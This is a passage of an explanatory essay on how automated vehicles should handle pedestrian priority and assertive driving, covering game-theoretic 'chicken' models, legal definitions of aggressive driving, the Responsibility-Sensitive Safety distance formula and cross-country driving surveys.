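Several of these duties depend on what a pedestrian intends, which a self-driving car can only infer from posture and movement. While the British government was revising the Highway Code, *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) asked whether someone walking up to a junction with a clear intention to cross would count as "waiting to cross". If not, pedestrians would have to stop to gain priority. A reader of a government driving blog, DVSA's *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), asked whether traffic leaving a fast, busy roundabout should now stop on the roundabout for a person waiting at the exit. Rule H2, which contains the new duty, lists no exception for roundabouts, but a driver who obeyed it there might surprise the driver behind.

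Austria's duty to give way resembles Germany's, and its cases show how much depends on what counts as "recognisably" wanting to cross. According to a decision on the legal site JUSLINE, one driver had failed to stop for a group at the edge of the pavement who were facing the other side of the road. According to another JUSLINE decision, drivers should, at least at first, assume when in doubt that a person wants to cross. People who give up because a car keeps coming at the same speed still count as wanting to cross, since drivers could otherwise escape the duty by ignoring it.

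That reasoning matters for software that learns from recordings. If a car holds 40 km/h and the person at the kerb stays put, the recording shows a pedestrian who did not cross. Thousands of such recordings could teach a prediction program that people at this kerb rarely want to cross, when they wanted to but didn't dare. The planner would then keep the car's speed up, which would produce more such recordings.

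Pedestrians also receive advice that assumes a human driver. The Bremen leaflet tells them to make eye contact with other road users, and Japan's Ministry of Justice advises them to show their intention by raising a hand or looking at the driver. A robotaxi may have nobody inside to look at. The person behind the wheel of a privately owned self-driving car may smile back but have no control over whether the car stops.

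### How often drivers stop

The Japan Automobile Federation, a motoring organisation, measures every year how many drivers stop for pedestrians at crosswalks, as the law requires. Its staff try to cross at two crossings without signals in each of the 47 prefectures, and count how many approaching cars stop. The share was 23 per cent in one survey (SoraNews24, *Japanese survey finds only 23 percent of vehicles stop for pedestrians*, 2020) and about 30 per cent a year later (SoraNews24, *Only 30 percent of Japanese drivers stop for pedestrians at crosswalks*, 2021). By 2024 it was more than half. So a self-driving car that learned from Japanese recordings made in 2020 would soon have stopped less often than local drivers, and less often than the law requires.

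British drivers do little better at side roads. O'Toole, Christie and Poulter (2025), in *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way*, observed 809 encounters in London between pedestrians and drivers turning off a main road. Only 31 per cent of drivers gave way to people who were approaching or waiting to cross. They gave way more often to a group than to one person. In a survey by the motoring company RAC, 21 per cent of pedestrians said that drivers never give way to them at junctions (RAC's *Two years on, half of drivers still unsure if Highway Code changes*). The observed figure is the better guide, because people remember near misses more readily than the times a driver gave way.

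Some of the drivers who don't give way may not know the rule. Poulter, O'Toole and Christie (2026), in *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions*, showed 584 British drivers pictures of junctions for 1.5 seconds each and asked how likely they were to give way. Drivers who knew about the 2022 change reported being more likely to give way, and so did drivers who saw simple zebra stripes painted across the side road. They were answering a questionnaire, though, so giving way didn't delay them. Poulter and colleagues also cite a finding from real crosswalks that drivers were 1.83 times as likely to give way to a pedestrian who had stepped onto the crosswalk as to one still on the pavement.

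The stripes seem to work on real streets too. The London borough of Westminster and the consultancy NRP put simple zebra crossings on side roads at 11 locations. CIHT's *Westminster trial shows side road zebra crossings can transform pedestrian priority* (2026) reports that compliance was only around 20 per cent at some unmarked sites and averaged 70 to 80 per cent after the change. Comparing these figures overstates the effect, because the first comes from the worst sites and the second is an average. But the change is still striking, since simple stripes without the flashing beacons of a full zebra crossing put no extra legal duty on drivers.

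Suppose two self-driving cars turn into one of these side roads before anybody paints the stripes. The first car's designers treat "should give way" as binding, so it stops for everybody who is waiting. The second car copies what human drivers most often do there. Since 69 per cent of drivers carry on, it carries on every time, and so gives way less often than the drivers it learned from. Once the stripes are down and most drivers stop, it stops every time, although the law hasn't changed.

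If cars turn in a steady stream and each driver decides independently, a pedestrian waits for an average of 2.2 cars to go by before one stops when 31 per cent of drivers comply. When 75 per cent comply, the first car usually stops. On the unpainted street, a lone law-abiding car may end up in a standoff with pedestrians who are used to waiting.

### A game of chicken at the kerb

When a car and a pedestrian both want to go first and the rules don't settle who does, they are playing what game theorists call chicken. In the original game, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, they crash. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) turned the game into a series of small decisions, a version that later papers call sequential chicken.

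The car and the pedestrian approach the same point along two lines of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). They can't swerve, stop or signal, and each learns what the other is doing only from the other's position. Both want to arrive soon and avoid a collision. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) measures how bad a collision is in seconds, as the delay a person would accept to avoid it.

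A simplified version of the model, with invented figures, shows how it works. Going slow delays a player by one second, and a collision is as bad as 100 seconds of delay. If one player goes slow while the other goes fast, the contest ends and the fast player passes first. The table shows what each player loses on the last turn, when they are one square away from the point where a collision becomes certain.

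| | Pedestrian goes slow | Pedestrian goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes slow** | Collision: each loses 101 | Car loses 1, pedestrian loses 0 |
| **Car goes fast** | Car loses 0, pedestrian loses 1 | Collision: each loses 100 |

If both go slow, they still arrive together, so the result is as bad as if both go fast. Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, but neither can see the other's choice in time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Here, each player chooses at random, going fast with a probability of 50.5 per cent. Each can expect to lose about 50 seconds, so both do better to avoid reaching this turn.

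Once we know the value of the last turn, we can work backwards. At two squares away, going slow together leads to that last turn, and going fast together leads straight to a collision. If we fill in the table again with those values, we find that each player should go slow with a probability of 66 per cent. Fox and colleagues' model repeats this step back to the start. In the simplified version, at ten squares away each player goes slow only 38 per cent of the time and expects to lose just under two seconds. Holding out at first makes sense because the other player will probably yield before the situation becomes dangerous.

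But Fox and colleagues found that, as long as position is the only signal, the best strategies for both sides always include some chance that neither yields in time. This is because a player who would never let a collision happen has no way to make the other yield. In this example, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 100 from ten squares away. Valuing a collision at a million seconds instead of 100 reduces the chance only to about 1 in 144, so players who care that much about avoiding one have to start yielding from further away.

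A car that always yields is such a player. Once pedestrians know this, they do best by going fast every time. They lose nothing by this, and the car is delayed at every encounter. Pedestrians can delay the car even without crossing. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for driving as social negotiation, includes a pedestrian who may be crossing or may only lurch towards the road and stop short. A car that brakes for every lurch can lose time to people who were never going to step out.

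How long the car waits depends heavily on how busy the street is. Suppose people reach one crossing point at random, all of them step out in front of the car, and the car needs a five-second gap to get through. With 600 people an hour, it waits about three seconds on average. With 1,800 it waits 17 seconds, and with 3,600 nearly two and a half minutes. If the gaps are always shorter than five seconds, the car never gets through.

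### Millard-Ball's city

Adam Millard-Ball applied the game of chicken to whole cities in a 2018 article in the *Journal of Planning Education and Research*. His summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), starts from the observation that pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone.

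Self-driving cars remove that fear. If the car has room to brake, a pedestrian can step out knowing that it is programmed to obey the law and can't be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan gridlocked in 2050, with people wandering across the streets and children playing basketball on residential roads. Cars would lose their speed advantage in dense centres, and trips there might shift to walking and cycling. He also expects self-driving cars to cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake.

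He doesn't treat this as a disaster. Cities could protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers. Or they could accept the change, create more pedestrian streets and have cars drop people at the edge of busy districts. California and New York have since made it harder to punish jaywalkers, so fences are now easier to use there than penalties.

The argument works best for crowded streets, as the waiting times above suggest, and it holds only if nearly all the cars are self-driving. If one car in twenty is a robotaxi, a pedestrian who steps out without looking will usually step in front of a human driver.

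### Do people take advantage?

*Understanding interactions between autonomous vehicles and other road users* (Parkin, Clark and colleagues, 2016) includes among its open questions whether pedestrians would accept smaller gaps in front of a car they know to be driverless. People still argue about this more confidently than the evidence justifies.

The best support for Millard-Ball comes from driverless minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that once local people learned the minibuses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did it for fun while commuters sat inside. But the minibuses were slow and a novelty, and jumping in front of one is much less risky than jumping in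 front of a car at 40 km/h.

In 2015 researchers at Stanford University sent a car around the campus with its driver hidden in a costume that looked like a car seat. Most pedestrians crossed in front of the apparently empty car much as they would with any other, and they hesitated mainly when it moved unexpectedly. But most of them were meeting such a car for the first time, and people can't exploit a car's caution until they have learned to rely on it.

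Soni and Fox ran the first test of sequential chicken with a real self-driving vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers walked across its path 20 times while it chose between slow and fast according to the model. For safety, the vehicle could not exceed 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger held a switch that cut the power when released. The volunteers had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them by a similar ratio. Of the moments when the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian won 57 per cent and the vehicle 43 per cent.

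The volunteers mostly did not yield at a distance and yielded more as they got closer, as the model predicts. The best fit implied that they considered a collision only as bad as three seconds of delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. The vehicle was moving at less than walking pace, so the figure is weak evidence of how people weigh serious injury against delay. The discomfort of nearly touching a machine may have been enough to make people give way, and they may also have trusted the passenger with the switch.

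Three emergency stops during the trial point to the second explanation. In each case the volunteer admitted testing the operator on purpose and being more aggressive than they would have been without the switch. Three stops in 540 crossings are few, but they are examples of Millard-Ball's mechanism, in which people push harder because they know that something will stop the vehicle.

The model may also overestimate how much people calculate. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* reports that real encounters do not match the Nash equilibrium. The model also doesn't let pedestrians step aside, although other models in the survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) do. If people wave each other through out of habit or kindness, a car that always yields will lose less time than the theory predicts.

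Robotaxis provide a rougher test. Waymo runs a busy service in San Francisco, which it could hardly do if pedestrians stopped its cars at every corner. The attackers who trapped passengers by standing in front of a Waymo exploited its caution, but they were few. This evidence doesn't refute Millard-Ball, because humans still drive most of the vehicles around those robotaxis, and Waymo has made its cars more assertive at crosswalks. Waymo's recordings could show whether people step out sooner in front of its cars than in front of others, and whether this is becoming more common.

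### Giving the car something to bargain with

If people did start to exploit self-driving cars, designers could in theory program in a small chance of not yielding. The chance would have to be real, because people would soon see through a bluff repeated across a fleet. With half a million approaches to crossings a day, as in the earlier estimate for Waymo in California, even a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision at each would mean that the fleet hit someone by design about every 20 days. Regulators are unlikely to approve that, and on a British zebra crossing, not yielding would break the law whenever the person had already stepped onto the road.

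A smaller but more frequent penalty might work as well. Camara and colleagues suggest annoying pedestrians with horns or spraying them with water jets, and Soni and Fox think that coming uncomfortably close may be enough. But a horn also annoys everyone who lives on the street, and discomfort will keep somebody who walks slowly or finds it hard to judge a gap on the kerb without stopping a teenager who is showing off. Soni and Fox note that in an extended version of the model a stronger player, such as a car, yields less often and wins more. By contrast, the first rule of the Highway Code's hierarchy gives the greatest responsibility to those who can do the greatest harm.

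In an article, researchers at the University of Sydney raise the opposite worry to Millard-Ball's, that self-driving cars might learn from experience that they can intimidate people on foot. They are studying "micro pricing", in which a car considers the delay it imposes on others when deciding whether to yield. They suggest basing priority on the number of people. A delivery vehicle without urgent freight would wait for a pedestrian, and a pedestrian would wait for a full driverless bus. They call priority "a political decision", which seems right, since a head count would often rank a lone pedestrian below a car with two people in it.

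Street design can settle who goes first in many encounters, so drivers and pedestrians don't have to negotiate. The Westminster stripes changed what both drivers and pedestrians expected, and monitoring found no significant congestion afterwards, even at a busy site where planners had feared it. A traffic light goes further, because it gives cars a turn during which pedestrians can't cross without openly breaking a rule, except in New York City, where crossing against the light is legal.

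## What makes driving aggressive?

A self-driving car that gives way to everybody can get stuck, so its designers have a reason to make it push a little. Few people would object to limiting this with the instruction "do not drive aggressively," but "aggressively" is hard to define. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, wrote on an archived web page titled *Aggressive Driving* that "most of us know it when we see it," which gives a car's planner no definition to apply.

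Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) changes lanes, and the driver behind it has to brake. The robotaxi then stays 15 metres behind the car in front, a distance it covers in three-quarters of a second. Whether this counts as aggressive driving depends on the definition.

### What the law counts

NHTSA's own definition of aggressive driving requires "a combination of moving traffic offenses" that endangers other people or property. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a page from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, attributes a looser definition to NHTSA that covers any driving "likely to endanger" others. Under that definition, following another vehicle at 15 metres might count as aggressive by itself.

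Florida Statutes' *Aggressive careless driving* (2024) lists six acts: speeding, changing lanes unsafely, following too closely, failing to yield, passing improperly and disobeying signs or signals. Any two of them, together or in succession, make the driving aggressive, regardless of the driver's intent. The robotaxi's driving probably meets this definition. A driver who follows a metre behind another car for ten miles may not meet it, because that is only one act, although Florida could charge them with something else. The list is also imprecise in places, since Florida forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" without specifying a distance.

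Georgia Code's *Aggressive Driving* (2022) makes it an offence to drive with the intent to annoy, harass, molest, intimidate, injure or obstruct another person. Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Other Laws* gives tailgating, cutting in and blocking other drivers as examples. Somebody who drives slowly in front of another car purely to annoy its driver is committing the offence, even if they break no other rule. A robotaxi that does the same thing is not driving aggressively under this law unless its software can have intentions of the kind the legislature meant.

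Under the Code of Virginia, driving is aggressive if the driver commits one of a list of traffic offences and either is a hazard to another person or intends to harass, intimidate, injure or obstruct someone. The same few seconds of driving would be aggressive in Florida, probably aggressive in Virginia and not aggressive in Georgia. All three legislatures had human drivers in mind, so a court applying these laws to a robotaxi would first have to decide who was driving it.

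### Anger, intent and disregard

Psychologists usually focus on the driver's state of mind. In a 2000 review, Leo Tasca called driving aggressive if it is deliberate, is likely to increase the risk of a collision, and comes from impatience, annoyance, hostility or an attempt to save time. A POP Center guide for police describes it as dangerous driving that "disregards safety and courtesy". Progressive's *What is aggressive driving?* similarly describes risky behaviour that ignores other people's safety, and adds that anybody can slip into it when stressed or in a hurry. Road rage is worse, and Zero Deaths Maryland, a state safety campaign, reserves that term for criminal assault, for example with a vehicle.

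Software presumably doesn't get annoyed, but other features of aggressive driving carry over to machines. Many cost functions include a term for saving time. A planner that accepts a slightly higher risk of collision to avoid ten seconds of delay does what Tasca describes, and does it deliberately, at least in the sense that its designers chose both penalties. A planner can also disregard others, as the selfish planner in the Munich experiment did by counting only its own car's risk.

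A car trained on recordings of human driving is harder to judge. It may cut in because an impatient driver in the recordings did, even if an inspector can find no penalty for delay in its software. Definitions based on motive also do little to help the driver behind, who has to brake just as hard whether the car in front has a hostile driver, is badly programmed or is taking somebody to hospital.

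### Thresholds for braking and distance

Insurers and engineers avoid the question of motive by measuring how the car moves. Progressive's Snapshot programme and Tesla's Safety Score both count hard braking, as did the 100-Car Study, an American project that filmed ordinary drivers for about a year to find crashes and near-crashes. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, quoted in an IEEE overview (2022), classes braking above a set level as an emergency manoeuvre. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) collects figures from research on everyday braking.

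| Deceleration | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | "Reasonable foreseeable" braking, in one study |
| 2.4 m/s² | Average braking outside emergencies, in another study, with outliers up to 5.2 |
| 2.9 m/s² | Hard braking, for Tesla |
| 3.1 m/s² | Hard braking, for Progressive |
| 5.0 m/s² | Start of emergency braking, under the UN regulation |
| 5.9 m/s² | Possible near-crash, in the 100-Car Study |

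Both insurers count braking at 4 m/s² as hard braking, but it is well short of what the UN counts as emergency braking. These figures serve different purposes, so they needn't match, but a designer looking for a single threshold for harsh driving will find values that differ by a factor of two or more.

An insurer that relies on a braking threshold can also blame the wrong driver. If the robotaxi cuts in and the driver behind brakes hard, the insurer's device would record the event against that driver, while the robotaxi's own record might show no hard braking. Lane changes seldom have a numerical threshold. The POP Center's list of aggressive behaviours includes changing lanes frequently but doesn't specify how often.

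Following distance is a better measure of tailgating. A common rule of thumb is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, while Tesla's score counts only gaps of less than one second, and only at 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. The robotaxi breaks the two-second rule, but at 72 km/h it is going too slowly for Tesla's score to count the gap. Such rules are also crude, since a two-second gap may be longer than necessary on a dry road and too short on ice.

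Automatic emergency braking uses another measure, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, show that this measure works badly for tailgating. If a car at 10 metres per second follows one at 9.99, the gap closes by a centimetre a second, so a system that acts two seconds before a collision would do nothing until the bumpers were 2 centimetres apart.

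### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

That gap is dangerous because the car in front might suddenly brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, had already based a model on this kind of reasoning in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of formulas for safe distances and for which driver must respond to danger.

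RSS tries to turn the "duty of care" in negligence law into mathematics. It doesn't promise that a self-driving car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't prevent its neighbours from swerving into it. The aim is a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. Five rules express this:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
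- Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into formal logic, says RSS draws the line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving. The paper calls both notions "fundamentally social" because they depend on what a particular society accepts.

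To apply the first rule, picture two cars on a straight road. The front car brakes as hard as anybody could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, at worst, is speeding up in the meantime. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)}

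where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ (rho) is the response time, from when the front car brakes to when the rear car does;
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- b_min is the least deceleration that the rear car will then apply;
- b_max is the greatest deceleration that the rear car assumes the front car will apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

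RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only if the gap is too small both lengthways and sideways, so two cars may drive side by side in neighbouring lanes. When the gap to the car in front becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake by at least *b_min* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the gap is still too small once it has stopped, it must not set off.

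A car that starts with a safe gap and always responds in this way will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When it stops being safe, there is still just enough room for the proper response to work. After that response, either the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same reasoning applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical reasoning.

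### Two safe gaps at 72 km/h

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. A cautious designer assumes a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and braking of up to 8 m/s² by the front car. A bolder designer assumes the same braking limit for the front car, but a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of at least 6 m/s² by the rear car.

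| Part of the formula | Cautious values | Bolder values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 20 m/s during the response time | 20 m | 10 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 1.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 66.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25 m | −25 m |
| **Smallest safe gap** | **about 63 m** | **22 m** |

Both cars obey RSS, though one keeps more than three seconds behind the car in front and the other little more than one. Many drivers would find the first car annoyingly slow to close up, and some would feel the second was tailgating. The formula can't show which following distance is right, because choosing its parameters already involves judging how aggressive the driving should be.

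The robotaxi's 15-metre gap is too short even by the bolder designer's standard. But if that designer assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², instead of 8, the required gap falls to about 14 metres and the robotaxi complies. Regulators also disagree on this number. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN regulation assumes a maximum of 7 m/s² for the other vehicle. A German rule quoted by IEEE allows cars to assume a maximum of 10. With the bolder designer's other values, the required gap is about 18 metres at 7 m/s² and 27 metres at 10.

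Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledged that a higher b_max allows for harder braking by the car in front but makes the self-driving car more defensive. If b_max is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 47 metres even with the bolder values. They therefore argued that regulators should set the parameters, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

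Jack Weast of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, treats the flexibility as a strength. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), he argues that what counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy, and that adjustable parameters let a car strike a "culturally sensitive" balance between safety and usefulness. A car that had to assume the vehicle ahead could brake like a racing car would leave enormous gaps, slow the traffic and irritate the drivers behind it. This is a good argument against extreme values, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 22 and 63 metres.

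### What IEEE 2846 leaves blank

IEEE 2846, an industry standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a self-driving car's safety model must include about other road users in several common situations, but it doesn't set the numbers. When the car is following another, for example, the model needs an assumed maximum deceleration for the vehicle in front. When it is approaching a crosswalk, the model needs an assumed maximum speed for pedestrians and a maximum response time.

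The standard gives these limits as symbols, without values, and sets no criteria for passing or failing a scenario. It requires only that the assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as technically possible and happening at a "credible or measurable rate". A literature review published alongside it shows that this leaves designers a wide range of speeds to choose from. In the studies it covers, pedestrians at crosswalks averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 metres per second, but one running jaywalker reached 12.4, about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car designed to allow for that runner would have to drive very slowly past every parked van.

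The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, according to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*. The 2022 overview nevertheless presents it as the only standard to offer a framework for acceptable risk. That seems generous, since the standard leaves others to set the acceptable level of risk.

Since then the group has added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, which lists ways to identify and validate values (IEEE, 2024), and an amendment that covers more scenarios and road users. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber (IEEE, 2026). Regulators sometimes attend, but only as observers. Under the original RSS proposal, regulators would have set the numbers, but the standard mostly leaves the choice to manufacturers.

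*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) found the same gap in a proposed European rule, which referred to "harsh" braking and steering without defining either. Each manufacturer could therefore have made its own assumption about what other drivers might do.

Another option is to take the numbers from traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how vehicles will move, infers braking and acceleration limits from the recorded movements of the vehicles around it, partly to avoid excessive caution. But drivers rarely brake as hard as they can. If nobody in the recordings exceeded 6 m/s², a designer might take that as the limit and accept the robotaxi's 15 metres as safe, even though a driver could brake harder in an emergency.

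### Objections and replies

The original formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two cars stop, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in the Intel-funded paper *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car, without having accelerated, responds after one second and brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 5 metres less before stopping, so the formula requires no gap. But the rear car gains 4 metres on the front car before it slows to the same speed, so it would hit the front car if the gap were smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so their work extends the model more than it refutes it.

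Real-world variation in grip and braking is a bigger problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap required between two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) under different assumptions about both. It ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car can brake far harder than the front one, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. Always allowing for the worst case would make a car "excessively timid", but without that allowance its proof of safety would fail whenever the worst case occurred.

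To fix this, they divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as a flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and use separate parameters for each. The proof then holds within each category, and the remaining risk is that the car misidentifies the category. This is probably an improvement, since engineers can at least test how often the car makes this mistake.

Others objected that RSS is about avoiding blame and would mainly protect manufacturers from lawsuits. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding. If a driver runs a red light and blocks the junction, a self-driving car that hits them would be at fault under RSS, even if it had a green light. Under RSS, the car can also break a traffic law to avoid a collision, such as by crossing a solid line.

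However, RSS does not let a car avoid one crash by causing another, even a milder one. Shashua argued that a car can't reliably judge how severe a crash will be, since there may be a baby in the back seat of the other vehicle. Presumably a car following RSS would therefore brake and stay in its lane in the barrier case, and the two pedestrians would die. Shashua acknowledged that society could choose a different rule and add it to the model.

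He also challenged critics to find a crash in which RSS assigns blame in a way that defies common sense. Mobileye had checked 37 types of crash, covering 99.4 per cent of the 6 million in a US government study, and found no such case. This is a fair test of the five rules but a poor test of the numbers, because different values can give different verdicts that could both fit common sense. Suppose a car follows 30 metres behind another at 72 km/h and runs into it when it brakes at 9 m/s². Under the cautious values, the rear car was far too close, but under the bolder values its distance was fine and the front car braked harder than anybody had to expect.

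### The dangers of driving timidly

Designers can't simply choose the largest gaps and earliest braking, partly because somebody may run into the back of the car, as happened to Uber and Zoox. Francesca Favarò and colleagues studied reports of self-driving cars' crashes in California between 2014 and early 2017 and found that most were rear-end collisions, typically with a human driver hitting the self-driving car.

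This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Rear-end collisions are common among human drivers too, and self-driving companies had to report minor bumps that most people never mention to the police. A car hit from behind may also have stopped for a good reason. In Waymo's comparison with human drivers, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles, its cars did not do significantly worse in any type of crash, so a self-driving car can evidently be cautious without being hit from behind more often.

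Weast plays down the danger of needless braking, arguing that it won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but he observes in the same paper that human drivers often follow too closely. The proposal in *Vision Zero* to brake earlier and more gently is more convincing. Some emergency systems brake at 1.5 g at the last moment, which gives the driver behind little time to react. A car that began slowing gently as soon as the gap became unsafe would surprise nobody, and a false alarm would do little harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this could prevent about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes, though they base the figure on reasoning about sensors, not crash data.

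Driving slowly may be less dangerous than drivers tend to think. In David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways, cars travelling well below or well above the average speed crashed more often. But many of the slow cars were slowing down to turn, and later research that allowed for this found much less extra risk in driving slowly.

Cautious driving more clearly harms traffic flow. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 72 km/h, a lane can carry about 1,060 cars an hour with the cautious designer's gap and about 2,670 with the bolder designer's. A busy motorway lane today carries around 2,000, so a fleet with the cautious settings could cause jams on roads that now flow freely. Cars can also hold up traffic by hesitating. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions with dead traffic lights, but some stopped to ask remote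 staff for confirmation. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Shashua's favourite example is a road in Jerusalem where one lane joins a larger road and then disappears, while drivers on the larger road are trying to cross the other way. An unassertive car gets stuck there, and others build up behind it. "No city would accept autonomous cars if they create traffic jams," he says in *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (The Register, 2018). Mobileye has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the problem is familiar to drivers who have waited at the end of a slip road.

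### One merge, two opinions

RSS helps explain why people in different cars disagree about the same merge. Suppose the robotaxi joins a lane where everyone is travelling at 72 km/h, leaving 30 metres clear in front and 30 metres behind. Its software responds in half a second and brakes hard, so it needs only 22 metres in front. The human driver behind may take a full second to respond and brake more gently, and so needs 63 metres on the cautious values, more than twice the gap the robotaxi left.

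When a robotaxi moves into a gap without braking, its passenger probably notices confident driving. The driver behind had an open road a moment ago and now has to slow down to get the distance back. That driver can't tell that the robotaxi measured the gap to within centimetres or that it doesn't plan to brake, so the move looks the same as one by someone who didn't check the mirror.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if everyone else can carry on undisturbed, because they consider it over-cautious for most societies. Even leaving each driver the gap they need would take 90 metres, with 22 in front of the robotaxi, 63 behind it and 5 for the robotaxi itself. In heavy traffic, a gap that long may never appear. The robotaxi then has to take some of the next driver's space or wait at the end of the lane, and how much it can take without seeming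 rude depends on what drivers on that road are used to.

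## How does normal driving differ between countries and cities?

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define driving culture as an informal pattern of behaviour that drivers in a community share, which goes beyond the traffic rules and sometimes conflicts with them. Driving culture is hard to measure because countries also differ in their roads, vehicles, policing and income, and because people in the same country don't all drive alike.

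### What drivers report

Psychologists often use the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks people how often in the past year they did things like racing away from traffic lights, from 0 (never) to 5 (nearly all the time). *Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours* (Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues, 2006) compared 242 drivers from each of six countries. The table shows average answers to three of the 19 questions, adjusted for age, sex and mileage, and the 2001 road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres cited in the paper.

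| Country | Sounds horn in annoyance | Follows too closely | Speeds on motorways | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1.29 | 0.92 | 2.41 | 7.5 |
| Netherlands | 1.07 | 0.82 | 2.31 | 8.9 |
| Finland | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.16 | 9.1 |
| Greece | 2.39 | 0.85 | 1.31 | 26.7 |
| Turkey | 1.89 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 73 |
| Iran | 1.75 | 1.21 | 1.35 | not given |

Drivers in the safest countries reported the most speeding on motorways, and Finnish drivers reported the most tailgating. British drivers were the most likely to admit forcing their way out of a junction. Özkan and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement may make drivers more aware of their offences. In Turkey, traffic on many roads moves well above the limit, so drivers there may not think of driving at that speed as speeding. If so, the questionnaire partly measures what people consider an offence.

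Honking is also hard to compare between countries. It is clearly aggressive in Scandinavia, but drivers in southern Europe and Iran also use it to thank each other. The question covers only honking in annoyance, so these different uses may not explain the whole difference. But answers to the three questions on aggression also grouped together differently in Greece and Britain, which suggests that the questions didn't measure quite the same thing in both countries.

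Nationality had a modest effect. Country accounted for 12.4 per cent of the variation in aggressive violations, 10.9 per cent in errors and 3.8 per cent in ordinary violations such as speeding. The rest was mostly variation between people in the same country, though some must be noise. The samples also didn't fully represent their countries, since all the Greek drivers lived on Crete and the Iranian researchers recruited partly through people they knew.

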